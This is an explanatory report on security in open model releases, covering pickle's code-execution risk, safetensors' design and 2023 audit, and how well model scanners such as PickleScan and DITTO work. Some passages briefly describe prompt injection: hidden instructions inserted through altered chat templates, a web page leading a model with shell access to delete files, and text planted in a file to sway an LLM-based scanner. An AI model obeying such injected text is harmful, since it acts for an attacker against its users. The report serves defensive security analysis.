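# Security and misuse consequences of informal conventions in open model formats and tools

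## What an open model release contains and how its conventions arise

An open model release publishes a trained AI model as files that anyone can download and run. Most of these models are language models, programs that continue a text one small piece at a time. The bulk of a release is the model's weights, the numbers (often billions) that training produced. Publishers usually put the files on a hub, a site that hosts models much as GitHub hosts source code. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) reports that the largest hub, Hugging Face, hosted around 2.1 million models in January 2026.

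A program can't use a model's weights without the layout of the network and the format for turning a conversation into plain text. Publishers mostly supply this information in whatever way the popular tools expect. One of these conventions lets a model file run a stranger's code when it is opened, and another lets a file in the release add instructions that the user never sees to a conversation.

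### From download to first answer

A model repository is the folder in which a publisher releases a model. On Hugging Face, it typically contains a documentation page (README.md), a configuration file (config.json), several tokenizer files, the weights in one or more parts, and sometimes Python code. The developer jifengwu2k (2026) notes in *Hugging Face Model Repositories* that the folder may not contain a complete description of the model's computation. Much of that description is in the software that opens the folder.

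Suppose a company wants to run Qwen2-7B, a language model from Alibaba, on its own server. It uses vLLM, an inference engine, which is software that loads and runs models. According to vLLM's *Integration with Hugging Face*, the engine starts with config.json, using a local copy if there is one and otherwise downloading the file from Hugging Face's hub. The file lists the model's settings, such as the 32 layers and 32,000-entry vocabulary in jifengwu2k's example for Llama, Meta's model family. The publisher chooses these values but doesn't have to write the file by hand. Hugging Face's course on language models shows that a save function in Transformers, the company's model library, produces config.json and the weights file together.

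Next the engine has to find the code for the network, which config.json identifies only by name. For Qwen2-7B the name is Qwen2ForCausalLM, and vLLM looks it up in a registry of architectures that its own developers have programmed. Alibaba's file therefore only selects code that vLLM's developers wrote. If vLLM has no version of an architecture, it uses the one in Transformers, according to vLLM (2025). If a model is too new or unusual for either, its config.json can point to Python files in the repository, which the publisher wrote. These files run on the deployer's machine if the deployer has switched on an option called `trust_remote_code`.

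The tokenizer turns text into tokens and back. A token is a numbered unit of text, such as a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. The tokenizer's vocabulary is in tokenizer.json, and tokenizer_config.json lists tokens that the publisher reserved for structural jobs such as marking where a message ends. The publisher supplies both files, but the deployer can override them with a vLLM setting that loads a different model's tokenizer.

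When vLLM loads the weights, it looks by default for files in safetensors, a format that holds raw numbers and a description of them. If it finds none, it falls back to PyTorch's older format, which relies on pickle, Python's built-in way of saving objects. Pickle files can execute instructions when a program opens them. Large models come in several files with an index. One example index in Hugging Face's hub documentation covers about 16 gigabytes in four files. Hugging Face's *Loading models* explains that the Transformers library first builds the network with random weights, then replaces them with the published ones, which it matches by name. The names have meaning only because whoever wrote the loading code expected them.

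The model can now run, but it cannot yet hold a conversation because it only continues a sequence of tokens. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* calls this the "critical insight" for understanding chat models. The company's application stores the conversation as a list of messages, each with a role (such as system, user or assistant) and content. A chat template, a small program in the repository, turns that list into a single text. *Chat Templates*, a page for Hugging Face's training library, shows the full template of Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct, a small conversational model from the same family. This template puts each message between two markers, with the role's name at the front, and finishes by opening an assistant turn, so that the most natural continuation is a reply. If the list does not start with a system message, the template inserts one that neither the user nor the deployer typed: "You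 are a helpful assistant."

The publisher normally supplies the template, because it has to match the format used in training. Two models that different teams trained from the same Mistral base use quite different markers, and Hugging Face warns that the wrong ones make performance drastically worse. Some publishers leave the template out, and the deployer then has to provide one. According to vLLM's *OpenAI Compatible Server*, every chat request fails until the template is provided.

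After this the tokenizer converts the text into token numbers, and the model computes a probability for every possible next token. The engine picks one, adds it to the sequence and repeats the process. Settings for this choice, such as how much randomness to allow, may come from another file from the publisher, generation_config.json. The loop stops when the model produces a token that means "end". The tokenizer then turns the new numbers back into text for the user to read.

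A GGUF release packs nearly all of this into one file, including the weights, tokenizer data and usually a chat template. The llama.cpp project, which makes an inference engine for ordinary consumer hardware, introduced the format in August 2023, according to PRONOM's *GGML Universal File (GGUF)*, an entry in the UK National Archives' format registry. The sequence of steps is much the same. The difference that matters for security is who wrote the file, because models usually start out in another format and someone has to convert them to GGUF.

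### The people behind the files

Siddiq and colleagues divide the parties into model creators, platform maintainers and model consumers. These three groups are enough for their subject, which is code that runs during loading, but the walk-through above involves more parties.

The publisher trains the model and uploads it. The hub stores the repository, displays it and, on Hugging Face, scans it for malware. Library maintainers, such as the Transformers team, write the code for each architecture and the save function, so they effectively choose the names and layout of the files everyone else must read. Developers of inference engines write their own versions of the same architectures and decide what their software will accept. The deployer picks a model and an engine, sets the options and makes the result available to users. The deployer and user can be the same person, as when someone runs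 a model on a laptop.

Re-publishers, who are easier to overlook, take a released model, convert it to another format or compress it, and upload the result under their own account. They usually compress it by quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits so that the model fits in less memory. The GGUF specification from ggml, the library that llama.cpp is built on, has one field for a model's author and another for whoever quantized it. Re-publishers can also add settings. *What's in a GGUF, besides the weights* (May 2026), from the engine NobodyWho, describes uploading a set of popular models with recommended settings bundled in. Conversion can also lose information. Many original repositories now have a field naming the token that marks a model's reasoning, but GGUF conversions typically drop it, so an engine cannot separate the reasoning from the answer without special code for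 each model family. Nobody intended harm by this, but a user who downloads a converted copy is running files that the original publisher may never have seen.

Each of these parties tends to assume that another is checking. According to Siddiq and colleagues, consumers trust the platform's interface and default settings, the platform trusts contributors to publish safely, and contributors rely on the platform for isolation and verification.

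### What makes something a de facto convention

A de facto convention is a practice that became standard through adoption, without a formal standards process. Pickle is the clearest example. *PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) calls it the de facto standard for exchanging models and attributes its spread to ease of use. Pickle came with Python, and PyTorch and other popular libraries used it to save models, so anyone who wanted those models needed software that could open pickle files.

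A formal standard, unlike an informal convention, is a document "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body", according to the ISO/IEC definition reproduced in Electropedia's *standard* (2013). Belleflamme (2000), in *Coordination on Formal vs. de facto Standards*, credits formal standards with higher quality and legitimacy, and de facto standards with speed. Speed has mattered a lot in this field. By August 2023, five months after the first release of llama.cpp, GGUF had already succeeded three earlier file formats.

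A default is what a tool does when its user chooses nothing, which makes it different from a convention. For example, vLLM prefers safetensors by default, but the deployer can change this with a single option. Defaults give rise to conventions, though, and the two are sometimes hard to tell apart. When an engine picks the next token, it may apply several adjustments to the probabilities, and their order affects the result. GGUF has a field for that order, but many files omit it and, as NobodyWho puts it, rely on "whatever llama.cpp does by default". llama.cpp's default order is therefore a convention for other engines, which have to copy it to get the same behaviour.

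A vendor's product choice is narrower still, because it is one company's decision about its own products. According to its error messages, vLLM requires a repository to contain either config.json, labelled "HF format", or params.json, labelled "Mistral format" after the French company Mistral. If only Mistral publishes models in the second layout, that layout remains Mistral's product choice, even though vLLM can read it. It would become a convention once unrelated publishers and tools relied on it.

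According to Farrell and Simcoe's *Four Paths to Compatibility* (2011), products can come to work together because one design wins the most adopters, a standards organization negotiates an agreement, a dominant player imposes its design, or somebody builds a converter. Farrell and Simcoe stress that these paths mix, as they do in open model formats. The config.json layout spread through adoption, but the company whose library writes the file also runs the largest hub, which gives it some of the power of a dominant player. vLLM's support for two layouts works like a converter.

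GGUF is a de facto convention under one company's control, so it fits the definition somewhat awkwardly. Its specification is public and anyone may implement it, but the team in charge has been part of Hugging Face since February 20, 2026, when ggml.ai, the group behind llama.cpp, joined the company. The software developer Willison (2026), in *20th February 2026*, treated the move as acquisition news. Hugging Face's *GGML and llama.cpp join HF* (2026) promised that little would change and that the team would keep working full-time on llama.cpp. Ownership alone does not seem to make GGUF a Hugging Face product choice, because independent engines depend on the format, and by March 2025 it was used widely enough for Kellas and colleagues to include it in their survey of the hub. GGUF is not a formal standard either. Its specification lists "standardized" metadata fields, and a field invented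 by a community may join the list if enough people use it, but no recognized body approves the outcome.

Safetensors is near the boundary between informal conventions and formal standards. Hugging Face released it in September 2022 and later handed it to a foundation. The transfer changed who maintains the format, but safetensors was already common because tools and publishers had adopted it. Under a strict definition, it would be a formal standard only if a recognized body approved its specification by consensus. A broader definition is also defensible. Farrell and Simcoe count small industry consortia as standards organizations and allow that the term could extend to open-source communities. By that definition, a format under a foundation is close to being a formal standard. The strict definition is more useful for security because it separates the question of why everyone uses a format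 from the question of who has the authority to repair it.

### Three kinds of harm

A convention that protects against one kind of harm may do nothing about another, so it helps to separate them.

The first is that loading a downloaded model runs a hostile program that compromises the user's machine, though the model itself may work perfectly well. Kellas and colleagues cite malicious models on Hugging Face that stole credentials or gave an attacker remote control of the computer. Siddiq and colleagues describe three ways such a file can reach the user: an attacker uploads an altered copy of a harmless model as an improvement, hijacks a trusted publisher's account, or tampers with the files in transit.

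A model can also follow instructions from the wrong party because of text it reads, even if no hostile program runs on the computer. A web page might contain a sentence that the model wrongly treats as an instruction, which is called prompt injection. An altered chat template might add a re-publisher's instructions to every conversation.

In the remaining case, the person running the model causes the harm, or at least uses the model in ways its publisher did not intend. The publisher can state a licence and list acceptable uses on the model card, the documentation page that comes with the release. GGUF also has a metadata field for the licence. The loading steps that vLLM documents do not include checking the licence or the acceptable uses.

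| Convention | Main harm it bears on | How |
|---|---|---|
| Pickle | Compromised machine | Opening the file can run a program |
| Safetensors | Compromised machine | Removes that route, since the file holds only data |
| Code that arrives with the weights | Compromised machine | The publisher's Python runs during loading if the deployer allows it |
| Chat templates | Obeying the wrong party; also compromised machine | The template writes the model's input, and the engine has to run it as a program |
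| Special tokens | Obeying the wrong party | Reserved markers show where one message stops and the next begins |
| Roles | Obeying the wrong party | Labels indicate whose instructions should win |
| Model cards | Harmful or unintended use | The publisher declares limits that other people may or may not respect |

The categories depend on who is acting against whom, so the same edit can fall under different ones. Suppose a publisher's chat template inserts a system message telling the model to refuse certain requests. If a re-publisher quietly replaces that message and a deployer installs the copy in good faith, the deployer has been deceived into running the model with the re-publisher's instructions. If the deployer removes the message on purpose, the problem is use beyond what the publisher intended. A signature that proves who made the file would help in the first case but not in the second,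 because there the deployer already knows that the file has changed.

One harm can also lead to another. A model with access to a computer's command line might read a malicious web page, follow its instructions and delete files. A safer weights format would not have prevented this damage to the machine, because the failure began when the model treated the web page as having the authority to give it orders. The relevant conventions are therefore those for roles and message boundaries.

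## Pickle: model files that can run programs

The official documentation for Python's *pickle* module calls saving an object "pickling" and loading it "unpickling." A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding the object, not just a record of its values, and Python carries out those instructions when it loads the file.

### How the pickle machine works

The module contains a small interpreter, which Kellas and colleagues call the Pickle Machine. It reads the file from front to back and keeps its intermediate results on a stack, a pile where items are added and removed only at the top. *SafePickle* (Ohayon, Gilkarov and Dubin, 2026) counts 68 kinds of instruction. Most are simple, such as putting a number on the stack, starting a list or adding an item to a list. The last instruction, STOP, returns the item on top of the stack to the program that loaded the file.

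Those instructions are enough for numbers, text and lists, but not for objects that a library defines, because pickle's developers could not know in advance how to rebuild every such object. Pickle therefore lets each type of object specify how to rebuild it through a method called `__reduce__`, which returns a function and the arguments to give it. When a program saves the object, pickle writes the function's name and the arguments into the file. When another program loads the file, the machine finds the function by name and calls it.

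Kellas and colleagues illustrate this with an invented library whose Tensor objects (a tensor is a grid of numbers, such as one layer's weights) keep their numbers in a separate file. The recipe for a Tensor is a function called `read_weights_to_tensor` and the name of that file. If the numbers are in weights.bin, loading goes as follows, leaving out some bookkeeping:

| Instruction | What the machine does | Stack afterwards |
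|---|---|---|
| Import | Finds the function `read_weights_to_tensor` in the installed library | the function |
| Push text | Adds "weights.bin" | the function, the text |
| Make tuple | Wraps the text as a list of arguments | the function, the arguments |
| Call | Removes both, runs the function on the arguments and adds the result | a Tensor |
| Stop | Hands the top item to the loading program | (finished) |

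If the Tensor is part of a larger Model object, the machine also creates an empty Model and attaches the Tensor to it.

Pickle is dangerous because of its import and call steps. The file holds only the name of a function, and Python looks for that function in the software the user has installed. The machine doesn't check whether the function has anything to do with tensors, or whether a real library's saving code wrote the instructions, so it would also call a function that deletes files or starts another program. The call happens before the loading program receives an object that it could inspect.

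*DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts the risky instructions into those that import something, those that call it and those that alter an existing object. Altering an object matters because the object may be outside the model, in the memory of the program loading the model. Loading saved objects has caused security problems in other languages too, but Kellas and colleagues consider pickle more expressive than the mechanisms in PHP and Java, which cannot call functions directly.

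Removing pickle's call instruction would make the format much safer but would also break harmless models. Qin and colleagues describe a model from the YOLO family, which detects objects in images, whose file calls a standard Python function, `getattr`, to fetch one part of the network by name. Another model uses the same function to look up its training settings. An attacker can also use `getattr` to reach functions that don't belong in a model.

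### Why PyTorch made it the convention

Most researchers build and train models in PyTorch, whose save function uses pickle. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* calls pickle the default format for PyTorch weights. A current PyTorch file is a ZIP archive containing a pickle file, usually named data.pkl. The archive's own name normally ends in .pt, .pth or .bin, so a user may never see the word "pickle".

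Pickle came with Python and could already save nearly anything PyTorch's users might invent. It also let a publisher put a network's structure and weights in one file. Ohayon and colleagues note that PyTorch recommends saving only the weights, but whoever loads them then needs separate code for the structure, which makes sharing less convenient. A weights-only file from an honest publisher contains nothing harmful, but it is still a pickle file and looks the same from the outside as a harmful one.

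The risk was publicly known several years before PyTorch existed. Ohayon and colleagues credit the security researcher Marco Slaviero with showing in 2011 that a pickle file can run arbitrary code. Python's documentation warns, "Only unpickle data you trust."

That advice works for a researcher reloading their own model, but ReversingLabs, a software security company, objects that it works badly on a hub, where the whole point is to load other people's files. Hugging Face recommends loading models from trusted people and organizations, relying on signed uploads, or converting from a copy of the model made for another framework. Trusting a publisher doesn't help much if somebody has stolen the publisher's login. Incentives are also mismatched, because the publisher gets the convenience of pickle while the person who downloads the file takes the risk.

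### How common pickle models are

The longest-running count of pickle use on Hugging Face comes from Kellas and colleagues and covers ten points between January 2023 and March 2025. They took the 2023 figures from two existing datasets and collected the later ones themselves. They included only repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month, whose number grew from 2,296 to 16,661. In March 2025, 44.9% of these repositories contained at least one pickle model, and 29 of the 100 most downloaded models were available only as pickle.

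Repositories with a pickle model drew more than 2.1 billion downloads a month. About 1.7 billion of those downloads went to repositories that also offered a safetensors copy. Engines such as vLLM pick that copy by default, so many of these downloads probably never led anyone to open a pickle file. The remaining 400 million or so went to repositories that offered only pickle, though some of these users will have loaded the file with a restricted loader, which permits only approved functions.

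Qin and colleagues got a much lower figure in 2026. They examined 10,023 repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, again with more than 1,000 monthly downloads each, and found pickle in 929 (9.3%).

The 45% and 9% results cover different sets of models, so they are not evidence of a decline. Kellas and colleagues counted all models in heavy use, including those uploaded years earlier, while Qin and colleagues counted only new releases. A model from 2021 that still gets a million downloads a month appears only in the first count.

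The two groups also identified pickle files differently. Kellas and colleagues used file extensions, which they acknowledge are only a proxy for what a file contains. Qin and colleagues also started from extensions and found 10,125 candidate files. They accepted 8,859 of these as pickle because the hub's pickle scanner had returned a valid result. They checked the rest themselves, partly by loading files inside an isolated container, and ruled out 580, about 6% of all candidates. Overcounting on this scale can't explain a fivefold gap, so most of the difference must come from which repositories each group looked at.

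Upload counts seem to show the opposite, but they include files in repositories that nobody downloads. Ohayon and colleagues report that users uploaded more than 1.3 million pickle files to Hugging Face over two quarters, against about 900,000 safetensors files. A single repository can hold many pickle files. Qin and colleagues found 9,544 in 929 repositories, about ten each. Some pickle files don't contain weights. The Transformers library automatically saves training settings in a small pickle file, and Kellas and colleagues saw such files beside fine-tuned versions of Llama 4 and Qwen 3, whose original publishers had released the weights in safetensors.

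The counts suggest that most publishers of popular new models have stopped relying on pickle, but that many older pickle models are still in daily use. The exceptions among publishers of new models include OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM, which all published pickle files in the period that Qin and colleagues studied. The most popular of the files had 7.2 million downloads a month. Measuring how fast the number of older pickle models in use is falling would require repeating the 2025 count with the same method.

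### Malicious models and suspicious ones

Reports about dangerous models on the hub use two very different standards. They call a model malicious if somebody has examined what its file does and found an attack, and suspicious if the file contains something an attack could use. The count of suspicious models is always far larger, and headlines sometimes present it as the count of malicious ones.

In the broadest search to confirm attacks, Zhao, Hou and colleagues (*Models Are Codes*, 2024) ran a detector for over three months on a copy of Hugging Face kept by Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, and reviewed the results by hand. They identified 91 of 705,991 models as malicious, roughly one in 7,800. Of these, 76 used pickle or a close variant, and the other 15 used a feature of the Keras framework. Some were researchers' proofs of concept that did no direct harm. Others gave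 an outsider remote control of the computer or stole information.

It is not always clear whether a model is a demonstration or an attack. One account had uploaded ten models with notes saying they were for research use and should not be downloaded. When a user loaded one, it opened a connection to an outside server and accepted commands from it. Zhao and colleagues treated this as a real threat, which seems right because a warning on a web page doesn't protect someone whose software fetches the model automatically.

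In early 2025, ReversingLabs found two models on Hugging Face that also gave remote control to an outside address, and their purpose was similarly unclear. Hugging Face's scanner had not marked either as unsafe. Karlo Zanki, who worked on the case, thought they looked more like tests of a new method than an active campaign, according to CyberScoop's *Hugging Face platform continues to be plagued by vulnerable ‘pickles’*. ReversingLabs reported the models on January 20, and Hugging Face removed both in less than 24 hours and changed its scanner. ReversingLabs did not report any victims.

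Protect AI, a security company, began automated scanning of models for Hugging Face in October 2024. Its *4M Models Scanned* (2025) reports that by April 1, 2025, the company had scanned 4.47 million model versions in 1.41 million repositories and found 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious" issues in 51,700 models, or about seven per affected model. The affected models make up between 1% and 4% of the total, depending on whether "models" means versions or repositories. The figures also cover formats other than pickle.

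Protect AI flags any ability to execute code as suspicious, whatever its purpose, so its figures are not a count of attacks. An older result has the same limitation. In a scan of more than 400,000 models, Protect AI found 3,354 that used functions able to execute arbitrary code, and the hub's own scans had not marked 1,347 of these as unsafe. The two scanners gave different results for those models, but that doesn't show that the hub missed 1,347 attacks.

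When people look inside flagged files, they mostly find nothing wrong. Hugging Face labels the function `getattr` unsafe, but Zhao and colleagues found no attack among the 3,775 uses they found in model files. Of the 8,859 labeled files in Qin and colleagues' sample, the hub marked 5,840 "safe", 2,998 "caution" and 21 "unsafe". Qin and colleagues inspected all 21 unsafe files by hand, and every one was harmless. Ohayon and colleagues say that about 98% of the files the hub marks unsafe are wrongly flagged, but they don't show how they arrived at the figure.

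Protect AI has a reasonable defence of its policy. Attackers can disguise harmful code, so a scanner that flags only code that looks malicious will miss some of it, and reporting every file that could run code may be safer. But if a third of ordinary pickle files are labelled "caution" and nearly all files labelled "unsafe" are harmless, users learn to ignore both labels.

### How well model scanners work

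ReversingLabs reports that Hugging Face saw three options for pickle: ban it, do nothing, or look for a middle ground. Hugging Face chose the middle ground, which in practice means scanning. The hub lists the functions that each pickle file imports. It also puts a small tag next to files that a scanner considers unsafe, as Trail of Bits' *Fickling’s new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) describes, but users can still download them.

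Most scanners rely on the names of the functions a file imports. ModelScan, from Protect AI, mainly uses a denylist of functions known to be dangerous. Fickling, from the security firm Trail of Bits, uses an allowlist and flags any import that isn't on it. PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, combines the two. A denylist can never be complete, because Python and its libraries contain too many functions, and an allowlist flags any harmless model that needs an unusual function. Neither can distinguish a harmless use of `getattr` from a malicious one, since the name is the same in both cases.

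To measure the errors, Qin and colleagues built a benchmark of 959 harmless and 92 malicious models. About a third came from the set that Kellas and colleagues had assembled. The rest were files from Qin and colleagues' own survey of the hub and nine attack files they made for testing. They inspected the survey files by hand and rechecked the older labels, which led them to clear one model that had been labeled malicious.

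PickleScan raised false alarms on 177 of the survey's 706 harmless models, which is 25.1% of the total and 25.4% of the 697 it managed to scan. The sample is not fully representative because it includes the 21 files that the hub had already marked unsafe. Without them, the rate is about 23%.

The results on the whole benchmark, including the new scanner that Qin and colleagues propose, were these:

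| Scanner | Files it could scan | False alarms on harmless files | Missed malicious files | Seconds per file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 79.3% | 4.9% | 8.4% | 0.16 |
| PickleScan | 98.3% | 28.7% | 0% | 0.21 |
| Fickling | 98.9% | 99.5% | 1.2% | 0.25 |
| DITTO | 100% | 0.7% | 0% | 4.21 |

The error rates cover only the files that each scanner could process, which makes the older tools look better. All three failed to scan the same seven malicious test files, so PickleScan's perfect score excludes them. Counting them as misses would give PickleScan a miss rate of nearly 8%.

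DITTO, the new scanner, checks how a file uses a function as well as the function's name. It steps through the instructions as the pickle machine would, but records the risky ones without executing them. It then discards the routine steps, which cuts the average record from 2,995 steps to 404, and passes the rest to a language model that judges whether they look like ordinary loading. This judging takes almost all of the four seconds. DITTO produced 20 false alarms over three runs. In seven, the language model described the file as harmless but then labelled it malicious. In the other 13, it lacked the context to judge the file reliably.

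These results are much better than any other scanner's, but they may not hold in daily use. Qin and colleagues tested DITTO partly on the same files they had used to find the older scanners' flaws. With only 92 attacks in the test, zero misses is also compatible with a true miss rate of around 3%, even if future attacks resemble the old ones. The results also depend heavily on which language model judges the files. When the researchers replaced the default model with GPT-4.1-nano, DITTO missed 24 of the 92 malicious files, mostly demonstrations that did no real damage. With Gemini-3.1-flash-lite, it made no mistakes. Using a language model also creates a new weakness, because an attacker can put text in the file meant to make the model judge it safe. DITTO resisted one such attempt in a preliminary test.

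Comparisons by other groups suggest that scanner error rates are generally not very stable. Kellas and colleagues found that ModelScan raised false alarms on 16 of 252 harmless models and missed 9 of 84 malicious ones. Ohayon and colleagues ran ModelScan on nearly the same collection, and it flagged every harmless file. They probably treated any reported issue as a verdict of "malicious", which would mean the results differ partly because the two groups defined an alarm differently.

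The choice of test files matters just as much. PickleScan cleared 93% of the harmless models in that collection but none of the 648 in a set that Ohayon and colleagues put together. Their own detector learns from how often each kind of instruction appears in a file. It wrongly flagged about 3% of harmless files when they trained and tested it on their own set, but about 39% when they applied it to the other collection.

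False alarms matter so much because real attacks are rare. Suppose pickle models are malicious at the rate Zhao and colleagues found, 76 in roughly 360,000. A scanner with PickleScan's false-alarm rate of 25.4% would flag about 1,200 harmless models for every malicious one. At DITTO's rate of 0.7%, it would flag about 33. The true rate of attacks is presumably somewhat higher, since no search finds everything, but it would have to be many times higher for most alarms to be real.

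A clean scan is also weak evidence that a file is safe. The two models that ReversingLabs found had passed the hub's check. Several research groups, including Kellas and colleagues with two files, have built malicious files that leading scanners missed, then reported the gaps to the developers. Kellas and colleagues also tested ModelTracer, a scanner that monitors what a model does as it loads. It raised no false alarms but missed 40 of 84 malicious models, and it has to load a suspect file to check it.

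Hugging Face has responded partly by adding more scanners. JFrog (2025), a software company that complained of a "staggering rate of false positives" in existing tools, joined in March 2025, and VirusTotal (2025), which collects the verdicts of many antivirus programs, followed in October. Their results now appear side by side on the hub's file pages. More scanners should catch more attacks, but agreement between them is weaker evidence than it seems, because most current scanners use the same method of checking imported names.

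The user still has to make the final decision and usually isn't equipped to do so. Kellas and colleagues describe a model for finding names in English text that has over a million downloads and that the hub's scanner marks as needing attention. To establish that the model was harmless, they had to review the file's operations by hand and then read the source code of the library that made the file.

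## Safetensors: a model file that holds only data

Hugging Face developed safetensors so that people could share PyTorch weights without pickle. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the model. A safetensors file does not, so the program that opens it has to do the rebuilding.

### What is in the file

The specification in Hugging Face's *Crate safetensors*, the manual for the official library, divides the file into three parts. The first 8 bytes hold the length of the header. The header is text in JSON, a common notation for structured data. It gives each tensor's name, number type, and shape, and the positions where its data begins and ends. An optional entry named `__metadata__` can hold other information, but only as text. Everything after the header is raw numbers, with no gaps between tensors.

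EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default*, an announcement from a non-profit AI research group, uses a small example: a file with one tensor called "embeddings", which has 10 rows and 100 columns. If each of the 1,000 numbers is 32 bits (4 bytes) long, the data takes 4,000 bytes and the header looks like this:

`{"embeddings":{"dtype":"F32","shape":[10,100],"data_offsets":[0,4000]}}`

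"F32" means a 32-bit floating-point number. The positions 0 and 4000 count from the start of the data, not the start of the file. This header is 71 bytes long, so the file takes 8 + 71 + 4,000 = 4,079 bytes. Real files can be slightly longer, because the specification allows spaces at the end of the header.

The loader has to check that all these figures agree. The official loader's source code, on the documentation site docs.rs, includes these checks:

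| Check | In the example |
|---|---|
| The header is no longer than 100 MB | 71 bytes |
| The header fits inside the file and is valid JSON | It ends at byte 79 of 4,079 |
| Each tensor starts where the previous one ended | The only tensor starts at 0 |
| The shape and number type match the space reserved | 10 × 100 × 4 = 4,000 |
| The last tensor ends where the file ends | 8 + 71 + 4,000 = 4,079 |

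If somebody changed the shape to 10 by 101, the loader would reject the file, because that many numbers need 4,040 bytes. It would also reject a file with 500 extra bytes at the end. But a shape of 100 by 10 would pass, since it needs the same 4,000 bytes, and only the software that builds the model could notice the mistake. The loader doesn't check the numbers themselves, so a file full of "not a number" values is valid.

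Some of the rules protect against files designed to exhaust a computer's memory. The loader never has to read more than 100 MB of JSON, and because tensors can't overlap, they can't take up more memory than the file itself.

Hugging Face's manual compares safetensors with nine other formats, in what its author calls a "very personal and probably biased view". The author thought H5, a format used with TensorFlow, would have been a great fit if not for its history of memory bugs and its 210,000 lines of code, compared with about 400 for safetensors. Protocol Buffers limits files to 2 gigabytes, which is too small for many models. NumPy's format didn't support bfloat16, a compact number type that is common in model weights. The drawback of safetensors' simplicity is that it can't store custom code, so the network's structure has to come from somewhere else.

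### The argument that loading is safe

PyTorch's *Safetensors* says that loading a safetensors file "cannot run arbitrary code on your machine." The argument for this has three premises: the format has no instruction that calls a function, the loader opens that file and not another, and the parser (the code that reads the file) is correct.

The specification supports the premise that a safetensors file holds only data, since the format has no field for naming a function to call. Data can still become code if another program treats it that way, as engines do with the chat template in a GGUF file. Safetensors gives other software much less to misuse, because its only free text is in the tensor names and the metadata, and a loader has no reason to execute either.

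The assumption that the loader will open the safetensors file often fails, because engines such as vLLM can fall back to pickle and many repositories offer both formats. In *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions*, Casey, Damian and colleagues (2025) found that 394 of the older repositories they examined that had added safetensors, or 98.7%, still had their PyTorch files. A deployer who wants the full safety benefit therefore needs software that refuses pickle files, because software that only prefers safetensors can still open them.

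A parser error can sometimes let a malformed file make a program read or write the wrong part of its memory, and attackers can use some of these errors to run code. Hugging Face wrote the safetensors library in Rust, which prevents most of these memory errors. But Rust doesn't stop a parser from accepting a file it should reject, and other developers have written their own parsers in other languages.

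### The 2023 audit

Hugging Face, EleutherAI and Stability AI jointly hired Trail of Bits to audit the library. Two consultants spent a week on the audit in March 2023, with access to the source code and documentation. Dahlgren, Hussain and colleagues (2023), in *Safetensors Library Security Assessment*, report ten findings: three of medium severity, three low, three informational and one they couldn't rate. They rated the library's memory safety "strong" but its arithmetic, its checking of input data and its documentation "weak".

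EleutherAI announced that the auditors found no critical flaw leading to arbitrary code execution. That is accurate for the library, but the announcement doesn't mention the finding the auditors couldn't rate, which was about code execution in a script that came with the library and converted pickle files to safetensors.

The auditors' most prominent finding was that the loader did not check for extra data after the last tensor. Someone could therefore attach a second file there and produce a polyglot, a file that is valid in two formats at once. One program might read it as a harmless safetensors model while another read it as a different model in Keras format. The auditors demonstrated the idea by making their report a PDF that also opens as a ZIP archive containing four example files.

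They also found the specification too vague. JSON's rules don't define what should happen when a name appears twice in a header. The official loader rejected such a file, Python's built-in JSON parser kept the last entry, and a popular parser for the Go language kept the first. One file could therefore load as different models in different programs.

When Trail of Bits reviewed the fixes on April 26, it considered nine of the ten findings resolved. The loader now rejects extra data at the end of a file. The specification forbids duplicate names, although it includes the caveat "Not all parsers may respect this." The remaining finding concerned tensors of size zero, which the auditors wanted the loader to reject. Hugging Face made the change but reversed it after discovering that PyTorch and other libraries produce such tensors in ordinary use.

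Hugging Face has not adopted the more ambitious recommendations. The auditors advised replacing JSON with a custom binary header, and adding a version number and an identifying mark at the start of the file before more people adopted the format. The current specification's claim that the ban on gaps prevents polyglots also seems slightly too strong, because the auditors described another way to make them, using the length field at the start, and the header limit blocks only some cases of this.

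The audit is good evidence that the official parser had no obvious route to code execution in early 2023. It was a short review of one version, and Hugging Face has since changed the library, for instance by adding number types smaller than one byte. The result also doesn't apply to other people's parsers.

### How the format spread

Casey and colleagues found that the first adoptions on the hub came six days after safetensors' initial release in September 2022. One person who had contributed to safetensors made all three of the commits (recorded changes to a repository) behind these adoptions, in the repositories for the language models GPT-2 and RoBERTa.

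The big changes were to default settings. By the May 2023 audit announcement, the Transformers library already chose safetensors files over pickle if the user had installed the safetensors library. The next steps were to install that library automatically and, a few months later, to save new models in safetensors by default. Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026) describes safetensors as the default format for distributing models on the hub.

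To measure how existing projects responded to safetensors, Casey and colleagues selected 1,032 repositories from nearly a million. Each was older than safetensors, contained a model file and had changed in 2024. Developers had made 4,889 commits involving model files in these repositories, and 418 of those added a safetensors file. About 400 of the 418 (95.7%) accepted a file from Hugging Face's conversion tool. Most of the others came after November 2023, which fits the plan to save in safetensors by default, though the study didn't test that explanation.

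The tool converts a PyTorch file and offers the result to the repository's owner as a pull request, a proposed change that the owner can accept or decline. Across 35,094 repositories, owners had accepted 13.9% of these pull requests, and 83.5% were still open. Casey and colleagues suggest that developers may hesitate or distrust the tool. But anyone can request a conversion of any public repository, so many of the pull requests probably went to owners who never asked for one and may no longer look at the project. Owners accepted 93% of the pull requests from Hugging Face's staff. The acceptance rate rose from 12.7% in 2023 to 30.6% in 2024.

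Only 27 pull requests had comments from at least two people, so there is little direct evidence about why owners declined. Some commenters wanted to test the converted file first. Others reported corrupted files or models that performed worse after conversion. Casey and colleagues worry that safetensors may alter a model's weights, but they didn't compare weights before and after conversion. The complaints could equally come from errors in the conversion tool or in the software that loads the converted files.

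Speed gave people a reason to switch even if they weren't worried about security. According to Hugging Face's manual, loading BLOOM, a large language model, onto eight graphics processors took 45 seconds with safetensors and 10 minutes with ordinary PyTorch weights. EleutherAI claims loading is around 100 times faster on a computer's main processor. For graphics processors, Hugging Face claims only that safetensors is at least as fast as PyTorch. All these figures come from organizations that were promoting the format.

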